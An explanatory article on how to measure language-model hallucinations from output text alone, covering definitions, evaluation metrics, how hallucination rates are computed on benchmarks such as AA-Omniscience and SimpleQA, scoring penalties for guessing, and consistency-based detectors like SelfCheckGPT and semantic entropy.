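# Black-box hallucination evaluation: measuring factual errors from generated text alone

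## What an evaluator can learn from text alone

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The output is almost always fluent, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement in the output that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. Black-box hallucination evaluation finds and counts these statements using only the prompt and the model's answer. Companies do this before releasing a chatbot to customers, and researchers do it to compare models whose makers keep the inner workings private.

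### False statements and unsupported statements

That definition combines two different faults. *HAD* (2025) does the same, defining hallucination as credible-looking output that is either factually wrong or unfaithful to its context. Output is factual if it agrees with established facts about the world, and faithful if the document or data in the model's prompt supports it.

Suppose a museum leaflet misprints the Eiffel Tower's completion date as 1899 instead of 1889, and a model summarises the leaflet. The summary says the tower is made of wrought iron, which is factual but unfaithful because the leaflet doesn't mention the material. The summary also repeats the 1899 date, which is faithful to the leaflet but false. An evaluator with an encyclopedia will accept the claim about wrought iron and reject the date, while an evaluator who has only the leaflet will do the reverse.

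Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage the source didn't support, even a true one. When people began asking models open questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues that still divides the field, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might not.

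As a remedy, they would require every evaluator to name the reference that settles what is true and to give a rule for which reference prevails when two conflict. They count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the reference, and label it "unknown" if the reference leaves it open. If the leaflet were the only reference, the remark about wrought iron would therefore be labelled "unknown", although it would be a hallucination under the older summarisation rule.

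The terminology can also be misleading, because two nearly identical terms differ on whether the statement is true. In the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a "factuality hallucination" is text that conflicts with world knowledge. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, follows earlier studies in using "factual hallucination" for content that is correct but missing from the source.

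Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of hallucination should depend on tone. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt, because such errors give the reader no cue to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four reported having done so in their own work.

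### Three levels of access

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares detection methods, sorts them by the information they use. A black-box method uses only text. A gray-box method also uses token probabilities, the numbers the model computed as it chose each token. A probability of 0.3 for the year in an answer, for example, is some reason to check the year. A white-box method uses internal states, the long lists of numbers that pass between the model's layers, and usually requires a copy of the model. The labels vary a little between papers, and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of detection methods and benchmarks, classifies token probabilities as white-box.

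Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's internal states, because its maker does not release the model and sells access through an interface (an API) that returns text. Some APIs also return token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned probabilities, for between 5 and 20 candidate tokens at a time. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) returned none. Anthropic's Claude models also returned none through their public API when *LLMbench* (2026) came out.

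However, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists interfaces from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek whose documentation offers up to 20 token probabilities per position, though the option may not work for every model available through them. Many current models are reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, which covers versions up to GPT-5.5, lists token probabilities as unsupported. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect from OpenAI's own interface. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did obtain probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. An evaluator who did the same would not be testing the models with reasoning on, which is the form that most needs testing.

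It is less clear why providers withhold these numbers. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used them to recover proprietary details of a model, including the size of its internal layers. That would be a sensible reason for caution, though they do not say it is the providers' reason.

Even the text can be incomplete. According to Microsoft's documentation, the model's reasoning tokens are hidden from users, who can only request a summary. The documentation also lists temperature as unsupported. This setting controls how random the choice of tokens is, so it matters to anyone who wants to draw several different answers to the same question. The forum post on GPT-5.2 suggests that newer versions accept the setting, but its writer could not tell whether it has any effect.

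### Four kinds of evidence

Without internal access, an evaluator can still compare an answer with four things.

One source of evidence is the model's other answers to the same question. The evaluator asks the question several times and looks for disagreement, on the theory that made-up answers will differ each time. SelfCheckGPT is one such method. The approach needs no outside information, but it is, as Belikova and Rykov put it, "only an indirect proxy for factual support", since a model can repeat the same mistake.

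An evaluator can also use a second language model, called a judge model, to decide whether the first model's output is correct or supported. The evaluator sends the judge the question, the answer and instructions, and the judge returns a verdict or a score. A judge with no other sources to consult can rely only on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same error as the model under test.

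Evaluators can judge claims more reliably against an external source or the supplied document, provided they find the right passage. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actor who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The search found no passage about Momsen, and the checking model labelled the answer a hallucination. When given a passage that named her, it changed its verdict to factual.

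Finally, an evaluator can compare the text with a known correct answer, such as one from a benchmark's answer key. This is the easiest comparison to get right, but it works only for questions that somebody has already answered, which excludes much of what real users ask.

In practice evaluators combine these, most often by giving the judge a document or an answer key. A comparison by Su and colleagues gives some reason to combine them more widely. It covered methods based on the model's own behaviour (some text-only, some not) and methods that retrieve outside evidence. When a method failed on an answer, a method from the other family was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method from the same family.

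### Flagging an answer and estimating a rate

Detection means finding out whether a particular answer is wrong, so that the evaluator can withhold it or send it to a person. Estimation means finding out how often the system errs, so that the evaluator can compare two models or decide whether to deploy one. Papers and product pages often don't distinguish between them, but a method can be good at one and useless at the other.

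If experts check 500 randomly chosen answers by hand and find 40 wrong, they have a decent estimate of the error rate (8%), but they can't tell from it whether any particular unchecked answer is wrong.

Judge models make this distinction less clear because they give a verdict on every answer, and people may be tempted to count the verdicts. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, 20 of them as wrong, and a judge then grades the same answers as follows (the numbers are invented).

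| | Judge flags as error | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. It flags 12 of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones, so its estimated error rate of 20% is correct, but only because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel. It is still a poor filter, since it lets eight wrong answers through and eight of its 20 flags are on right answers. If the judge catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates on a better model with 10 wrong answers in 100, it will flag six wrong answers and nine right ones, for an estimate of 15%. On a worse model with 50 wrong answers in 100, it will flag 30 wrong answers and five right ones, for an estimate of 35%. The true error rates of these two models differ by 40 percentage points,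 but the judge's estimates differ by only 20.

A detector can also rank errors perfectly but give the wrong error rate. Suppose it gives each of the 20 wrong answers a risk score of 0.4 and each of the 80 right answers 0.3. A reviewer who works down the list from the highest score will find all the errors first. But someone who reads the scores as probabilities and averages them over the 100 answers will report an error rate of 32%, when the true rate is 20%.

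### Reading the scores

The usual measures are all computed from a table like the one above. Below, the "positive" class is always the error, so a detector does well when it flags wrong answers. Some papers use the opposite convention, so each paper's choice is worth checking.

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of right answers that it doesn't flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.5 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 12 of 20, or 60%, and it depends heavily on how common errors are. For the better model, which has 10 wrong answers, the same judge's precision is 6 of 15, or 40%, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same.

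Published reports do not always make clear whether a figure is precision, sensitivity or specificity. Su and colleagues used a judge that had both the correct answer and supporting evidence, and asked four students to verify its labels on 1,602 answers. The students agreed with 97.42% of the 890 "hallucination" labels and 99.02% of the 712 others. The 97.42% is a precision. These percentages imply that the judge correctly flagged about 867 errors and missed about seven, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 99%. A similar calculation puts its specificity near 97%. These results are very good for a judge that had the correct answers, though being asked to confirm existing labels may have nudged the students towards agreement.

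Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers are right. The judge in the table agrees with the human labels on 84 answers out of 100. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human annotators and the judge each mark 20% of the answers as wrong. If their labels were independent, both would mark an answer wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Their observed agreement is 84%, which gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

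Many detectors return a risk score, and the user chooses the threshold for flagging an answer. AUROC measures such a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. The yes-or-no judge in the table gets 75%, and the detector that scored every error 0.4 and everything else 0.3 gets 100%. AUROC measures only how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones, so it can't be used to infer the error rate.

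Real detectors do considerably worse than that. Li and colleagues ran 16 of them over 17 datasets, with answers from four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The text-only methods averaged between 60.6% and 67.6%, depending on the model. On the smallest model, text-only methods averaged 66.1%, methods that use token probabilities 66.5%, and methods that use internal states 65.9%. So access to more than the text does not by itself help much on average, although the best internal-state method reached 75.5% on that model and the worst only 56.7%. Asking the model to state its own confidence was the weakest text-only method there, at 58.0%, while the three that compared repeated answers scored between 67.9% and 69.3%.

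These figures may not hold for the large commercial models, whose internal states outsiders cannot test. None of the black-box detectors in the comparison looked anything up, so the figures also leave out much of what a text-only evaluator can do. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels of right and wrong, so a detector's score depends partly on how accurate those labels were.

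## Deciding what counts as an error and what to divide by

An error rate is a fraction, and an evaluator has to choose its numerator and denominator before grading anything. In the examples so far, each answer was either right or wrong, and the error rate was the number of wrong answers divided by the total. But a long answer can contain one false date among thirty true statements, and "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong.

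### Answers, sentences, claims and spans

Evaluators usually grade whole answers, sentences, claims (single statements that someone can check separately) or spans (stretches of text that an annotator marks as wrong). The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a model writes ten biographies of 20 claims each, and ten of the 200 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 5%. The error rate per answer is 100% if each biography contains one false claim, but 10% if one biography contains all ten. A publisher that rejects any biography with a mistake needs the rate per answer. An editor who corrects mistakes one at a time cares more about the rate per claim, which is what the benchmark HalluHard reports.

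Counting claims requires a rule for splitting sentences. "The Eiffel Tower, a wrought-iron structure in Paris, was completed in 1899" has an error rate of 100% if it counts as one claim, but one third if it is split into claims about the material, the city and the date. Adding a fourth claim, "the Eiffel Tower is a structure", lowers the rate to one quarter. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the measurement and warn against comparing per-claim results that use different splitting rules.

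Counting by sentence raises a similar problem, because many sentences make no factual claim. The benchmark ANAH has a separate "No Fact" label for these. Without this label, an evaluator might count "I hope this helps!" as a correct sentence, and a model that added more such sentences would get a lower error rate.

Spans are the most detailed unit and the hardest to score. Suppose a summary contains the phrase "completed in 1899" and the date is wrong. A detector marks "1899", but the human annotator marks the whole phrase. The detector scores 0 on exact match. The usual alternative is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which measures how much the two markings overlap. The detector's F1 is 0.38 when counted in characters, because its precision is 1 but its recall is only 4/17. The F1 is 0.5 when counted in words and 1 when counted in whole sentences.

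Belikova and Rykov give a case in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, entities (such as names) or sentences, and on the metric that goes with each. That range covers only span scores, so it doesn't measure how far a span score would differ from a rate per claim or per answer.

Belikova and Rykov also measured how much people disagree about where an error begins and ends. They used Mu-SHROOM, a test set of model outputs that keeps each annotator's markings separately. Its English part has 154 examples with 1,665 sets of markings. They treated each annotator's markings as a detector's output and scored them against the characters that most of the other annotators had marked. The average character F1 was 0.65, and the average exact match was 0.29. So a detector with a character F1 of 0.6 on this data may be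 doing nearly as well as a person.

Their proposed metric gives full credit for any marking that falls inside the annotated region. This is reasonable if the annotator's boundaries were somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy to exploit. In a stress test, marking a single character inside each error covered about 3% of the annotated text and still got a perfect score. They recommend reporting the metric with a measure of overlap.

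### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

How the errors got into the test set also matters. Belikova and Rykov call errors natural if a model made them while doing the intended task and researchers found them afterwards. Semi-natural, or elicited, errors are also the model's own, but the researchers set out to provoke them. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the passage a model needs to answer, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause trouble. Synthetic errors are ones the researchers create, as in FAVA-Bench, which inserts false statements into text.

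Only natural errors can show how often a system goes wrong in use, and only for questions like those in the sample. The rate of elicited errors depends heavily on how hard the researchers tried to provoke them, and the researchers choose the rate of synthetic errors themselves.

Provoked and invented errors are still useful for testing detectors and judges, because these tests need many errors. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, researchers must check about 5,000 natural answers to collect 100 errors. But a detector may learn to spot traces of how the errors were made, and then do worse on real ones. A test set with a higher share of errors than natural answers have also inflates the detector's precision. The judge in the earlier example had a precision of 40% when 10% of the answers were wrong, but would reach 86% if half of them were.

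### Three denominators

Now suppose the evaluator scores whole answers to short questions, so each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. Two models answer the same 100 questions (the numbers are again invented).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Abstained | 10 | 48 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 33% | 23% |
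| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% |

All three percentages are correct, and people call all three a hallucination rate. The share of all questions is the chance that a user who asks something will get a false answer. The share of attempts is the chance that an answer the model gives is false, so a user needs it to decide how far to trust an answer. The share of questions not answered correctly is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly.

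Model B does better on all three measures, but the margin varies widely. Model A's error rate is about 1.4 times model B's when dividing by attempts and 3.75 times when dividing by questions not answered correctly. The three measures can also rank models differently. A model with 80 right answers, 15 wrong ones and five abstentions would be wrong on 16% of its attempts, which is better than model B, but its rate would be 75% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is much worse.

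Dividing wrong answers by questions not answered correctly can make the rate rise when a model improves. Suppose model B's developers teach it the answers to 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 60 right answers, the same 12 wrong ones and 28 abstentions. Its rate rises from 20% to 30% because the denominator has shrunk from 60 to 40. Someone who looked only at this rate would conclude that the model had started to hallucinate more.

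### What AA-Omniscience measures

The most prominent "hallucination rate" of this last type comes from a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. They describe the rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model doesn't know the answer. A judge model compares each answer with a key and labels it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The rate is then

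hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

A partial answer counts in the denominator but not in the numerator. A model can therefore lower its error rate by giving vague answers if the judge labels them partial instead of incorrect.

The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for abstaining. It runs from −100 to 100. Model A would get 30 and model B 28.

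At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) had the lowest hallucination rates.

The rates over the other denominators can be calculated from these figures. Fable 5.1 had 68% right and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate must be around 22/32, or 69%. For Carbon, let c be the percentage it got right. Its net score of 54 means that it got c − 54 percent wrong, and its hallucination rate of 11% means that this equals 11% of 100 − c, so c is about 59. Carbon was therefore wrong on about 5% of all questions, and gave a partial answer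 or none on about 37%. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was much more likely to give a partial answer or none when it failed to answer correctly.

These rates are easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". That wording suggests a share of all the questions asked, but the rate isn't that for either Carbon or Argon, and Artificial Analysis' page gave roughly that figure for Argon, not Carbon. The article also puts the figure next to error rates for summaries, which measure a different task and use a different denominator.

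The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. In mid-September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the older version of the benchmark showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The two versions of the benchmark are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower as a result, but Fable 5.1's net score is three points higher than it was on the old version in September, although the pages record no change to the model.

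Removing easy questions that a model answered correctly changes its accuracy and its share of wrong answers, but not its hallucination rate. If model A loses 20 such questions, its accuracy drops from 60% to 50% and its share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 37.5%. Its hallucination rate stays at 75% because the formula doesn't count correct answers. This is one advantage of the formula, but it doesn't help when the new version also contains new questions.

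Even scores on the original version should be compared with care, because the judge changed twice. The company replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then replaced that with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed a slight rise in scores that month to more robust grading across the evaluations it had updated. A difference between one model's July score and another's September score may therefore partly reflect the change of judge.

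### Grading against an answer key

AA-Omniscience follows a design that OpenAI popularized with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions described in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2024). Each question is meant to have one indisputable answer. A judge model compares the tested model's answer with the answer key and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. This grading is fairly easy because it requires only matching two short answers, not knowledge of the fact itself.

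The method depends on the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues had a second person answer each question independently and kept only the questions on which both people agreed. They then gave 1,000 of these questions to a third person, whose answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or contradictory sources, so they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty.

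An answer key that marks 3% of right answers as wrong hardly matters while models do badly. If a model is wrong on half the questions, the key adds about 1.5 points to its apparent error rate. But if a model is wrong on only 5%, the key raises its apparent error rate to nearly 8%, and more than a third of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. A difference of a point or two between two strong models may then arise only because one of them gives more of the same wrong answers as the key.

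Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google tried to fix this in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed duplicate questions, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and revised the instructions to the judge, which left 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on an F1 measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions attempted. So at its release, the cleaned benchmark was still hard for models that had to answer from memory.

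GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly without web search, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version of the model that could search. Since about 3% of the answer key is faulty, there is little room for improvement above 90%. Search also turns the test into a measure of whether a model can find a page with the answer and copy it correctly. That ability is useful and closer to how many people now use these systems, but it reveals little about what the model will invent when the search finds nothing. AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, so it still tests memory.

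Another weakness of published keys is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This suggests that the two sets are about equally hard, but it can't rule out later contamination because the comparison dates from the launch.

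### Does the scoring encourage guessing?

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards models for guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing never does worse, however small p is. Nine of the ten widely used evaluations they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint when it launched AA-Omniscience, but added that an attempt that might fail can still be useful elsewhere, for example in coding.

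The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of one point, above 75% with three points, and above 90% with nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the model can use it to decide whether to answer.

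In results OpenAI published with the paper, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two points, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

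The arithmetic is correct, and the incentive is real for anyone who wants to top such a leaderboard. It is harder to tell whether that incentive explains why models hallucinate. A benchmark score affects a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use scores to choose between versions. They plausibly do, but the argument about expected points doesn't show how much of the problem this accounts for. OpenAI, for instance, released gpt-5-thinking-mini, a model with slightly lower accuracy and far more abstentions, even though most leaderboards at the time gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also trace the first appearance of these errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and no benchmark is involved. In their account, the scoring helps explain why the errors persist.

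A penalty also works only if the model is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering under a three-point penalty and lose points. The scores will reveal the problem, but the model needs better calibration before it can abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

There is also no neutral penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, model A beats model B by 60 to 40. With a penalty of one point, model A still wins, by 30 to 28, but with a penalty of three points it loses, by −30 to 4. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 1.1 points. Someone coming up with pub-quiz questions might reasonably prefer model A, while someone checking drug interactions should prefer model B. An evaluator who publishes a single score has chosen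 the penalty for the reader and should at least state it.

Combining measures can hide the decision. Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. With these weights, model A earns 7.25 points out of 15 and model B earns 8, so the index reverses the order of the net score. The effective penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the model. Turning one of model A's ten abstentions into a right answer would gain it about 0.004 points, while turning it into a wrong answer would lose it 0.125. To maximize its index score, model A should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is at least about 97%, compared with about 50% for model B. There is no obvious reason to want this difference, which probably results from adding two percentages with different denominators.

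### How many times to ask

Chatbots give varying answers to the same question, so an evaluator must also decide whether to ask once or many times. Artificial Analysis asks a model each of its 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions once. If the model gets 22% of them wrong, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about 1.5 percentage points. The margin on its hallucination rate is about twice as large, because that rate covers only the 960 or so questions the model didn't answer correctly.

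The opposite approach is to ask a few questions repeatedly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark it is running in 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. They annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, covering simple facts and contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratically important questions.

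Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, and several described rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer. A benchmark that asked each question once could have found these inconsistencies only by luck.

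Asking daily for ten weeks could produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they wouldn't be worth 1,540 separate questions. If a chatbot always answers a question in the same way, the second answer adds nothing to the first. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of questions, m is the number of times the evaluator asks each one, and r is the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same question. With 22 questions, 70 repeats and an r of 0.5, the effective sample is about 43. Someone who wants a general error rate should therefore spend the budget on more questions. Repeats are for finding out whether a chatbot that was right today will be right tomorrow. Over ten weeks they also pick up changes in the news, in search results and in the product itself, so a changed answer isn't always the result of chance.

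Google DeepMind's benchmark is designed to measure this kind of reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy prompts in families of four closely related versions. They compared a model's accuracy on a single attempt with whether it succeeded at least once and whether it succeeded every time.

These measures diverge quickly as the number of attempts grows. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and each attempt is independent, it will get four attempts in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and ten in a row 74% of the time. But if its errors all fall on the same 3% of questions, it will answer the other 97% correctly every time. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires asking each question repeatedly.

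Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeats and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The gap between this strict score and the lenient one, which requires only one success per family, was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score and Google's own best model came third.

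The absolute numbers are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose the original prompts partly for being hard for machines. A prompt qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found the failure shocking. In the terms used above, these are elicited errors. Most of them aren't factual errors either, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

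## Comparing an answer with the model's other answers

An evaluator without an answer key can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. The software picks each word partly at random, so the wording will vary, but a fact that the model has learned well should turn up in nearly every answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model trained on many articles about Lionel Messi will give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". Many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the model may well produce a different one each time. Someone who sees only the text can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each answer comes up.

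Disagreement among a model's answers to the same prompt is strong evidence of error. If five answers give five different birth years for one person, at least four are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### SelfCheckGPT step by step

The evaluator starts with the answer to be checked (the main answer) and draws N more samples from the model with randomness switched on. The evaluator then splits the main answer into sentences and compares each sentence with each sample. This gives each sentence a score between 0 (the samples are consistent with it) and 1 (they aren't). Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods, and of the two best, one used an entailment model and the other a prompted language model.

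An entailment model is a fairly small classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the first text is a sample and the second is the sentence under test. The classifier produces a raw score for each of the three outcomes, and the method keeps only the scores for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c):

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

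The sentence's score is the average of this number over the N samples.

Because the formula drops the neutral outcome, a sample that doesn't mention the point at all can count as moderate evidence against the sentence. For example, if the classifier puts 95% on neutral, 3% on contradiction and 2% on entailment, the formula gives 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6.

In the prompt variant, the evaluator gives a language model one sample as context, followed by the sentence, and asks whether the context supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score is again the average:

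score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Suppose the main answer contains the sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1871", and the replies for five samples are yes, no, no, yes, no. The score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. This score is not the probability that the sentence is false, and the evaluator still has to choose a threshold for flagging it. Of the three samples that got a "no", one might give a different birthplace, while the other two leave out her birth. Under this prompt, omissions and contradictions both get a "no", so a true but minor detail in a long answer can get a high score because the model doesn't always mention it.

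### The GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old. They had it write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and drew 20 samples for each. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as having major inaccuracies, 33.1% as having minor ones and 27.0% as accurate.

The main measure was AUC-PR, the area under the curve that plots a detector's precision against its sensitivity as the threshold changes. The prompt variant scored 93.4 out of 100 and the entailment variant 92.5. These scores should be compared with 73.0, the score for random guessing, which is high because 73% of the sentences were wrong, so about 73% of randomly flagged sentences would be too.

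The prompt variant scored 67.1 at finding accurate sentences, compared with 27.0 for guessing. In a harder test, Manakul and colleagues removed the articles that GPT-3 had made up entirely and used the method to find sentences with major errors in the rest. The prompt variant scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing. The method was clearly useful, but it was much better at recognizing a wholly invented biography than at finding the errors in a partly accurate one.

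It did beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, the best of which scored 87.5 on the main task. An evaluator without access to those probabilities can use ones from an open model that reads the same text, but when Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA, it scored only 74 to 81. A much cruder text-only method scored 85.6. It finds the word in each sentence that is rarest across the samples and treats a very rare word as a sign of hallucination.

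Twenty samples may be more than necessary. Sentence scores averaged over each article correlated with the human scores at 0.783 with 20 samples and 0.765 with four. Using fewer samples could hurt detection of individual false sentences more, because averaging over an article partly cancels errors in the sentence scores.

Finally, Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The prompt variant's score on the main task barely changed, but its score on the harder task rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and the correlation for whole articles rose to 0.859. Repeated answers are therefore a substitute for a good source when none is available.

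### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer, whereas Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, score the question by measuring how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, given the same prompt about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

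The evaluator draws several answers (ten in the main experiments) and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. "Born in Lyon in 1871" and "born in Lyon" go in separate groups because only the first implies the other. The evaluator uses an entailment model or a prompted language model to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group.

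The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues also give a "discrete" version that needs only text. If n_i of the M answers fall into group i, then p_i = n_i / M and

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats

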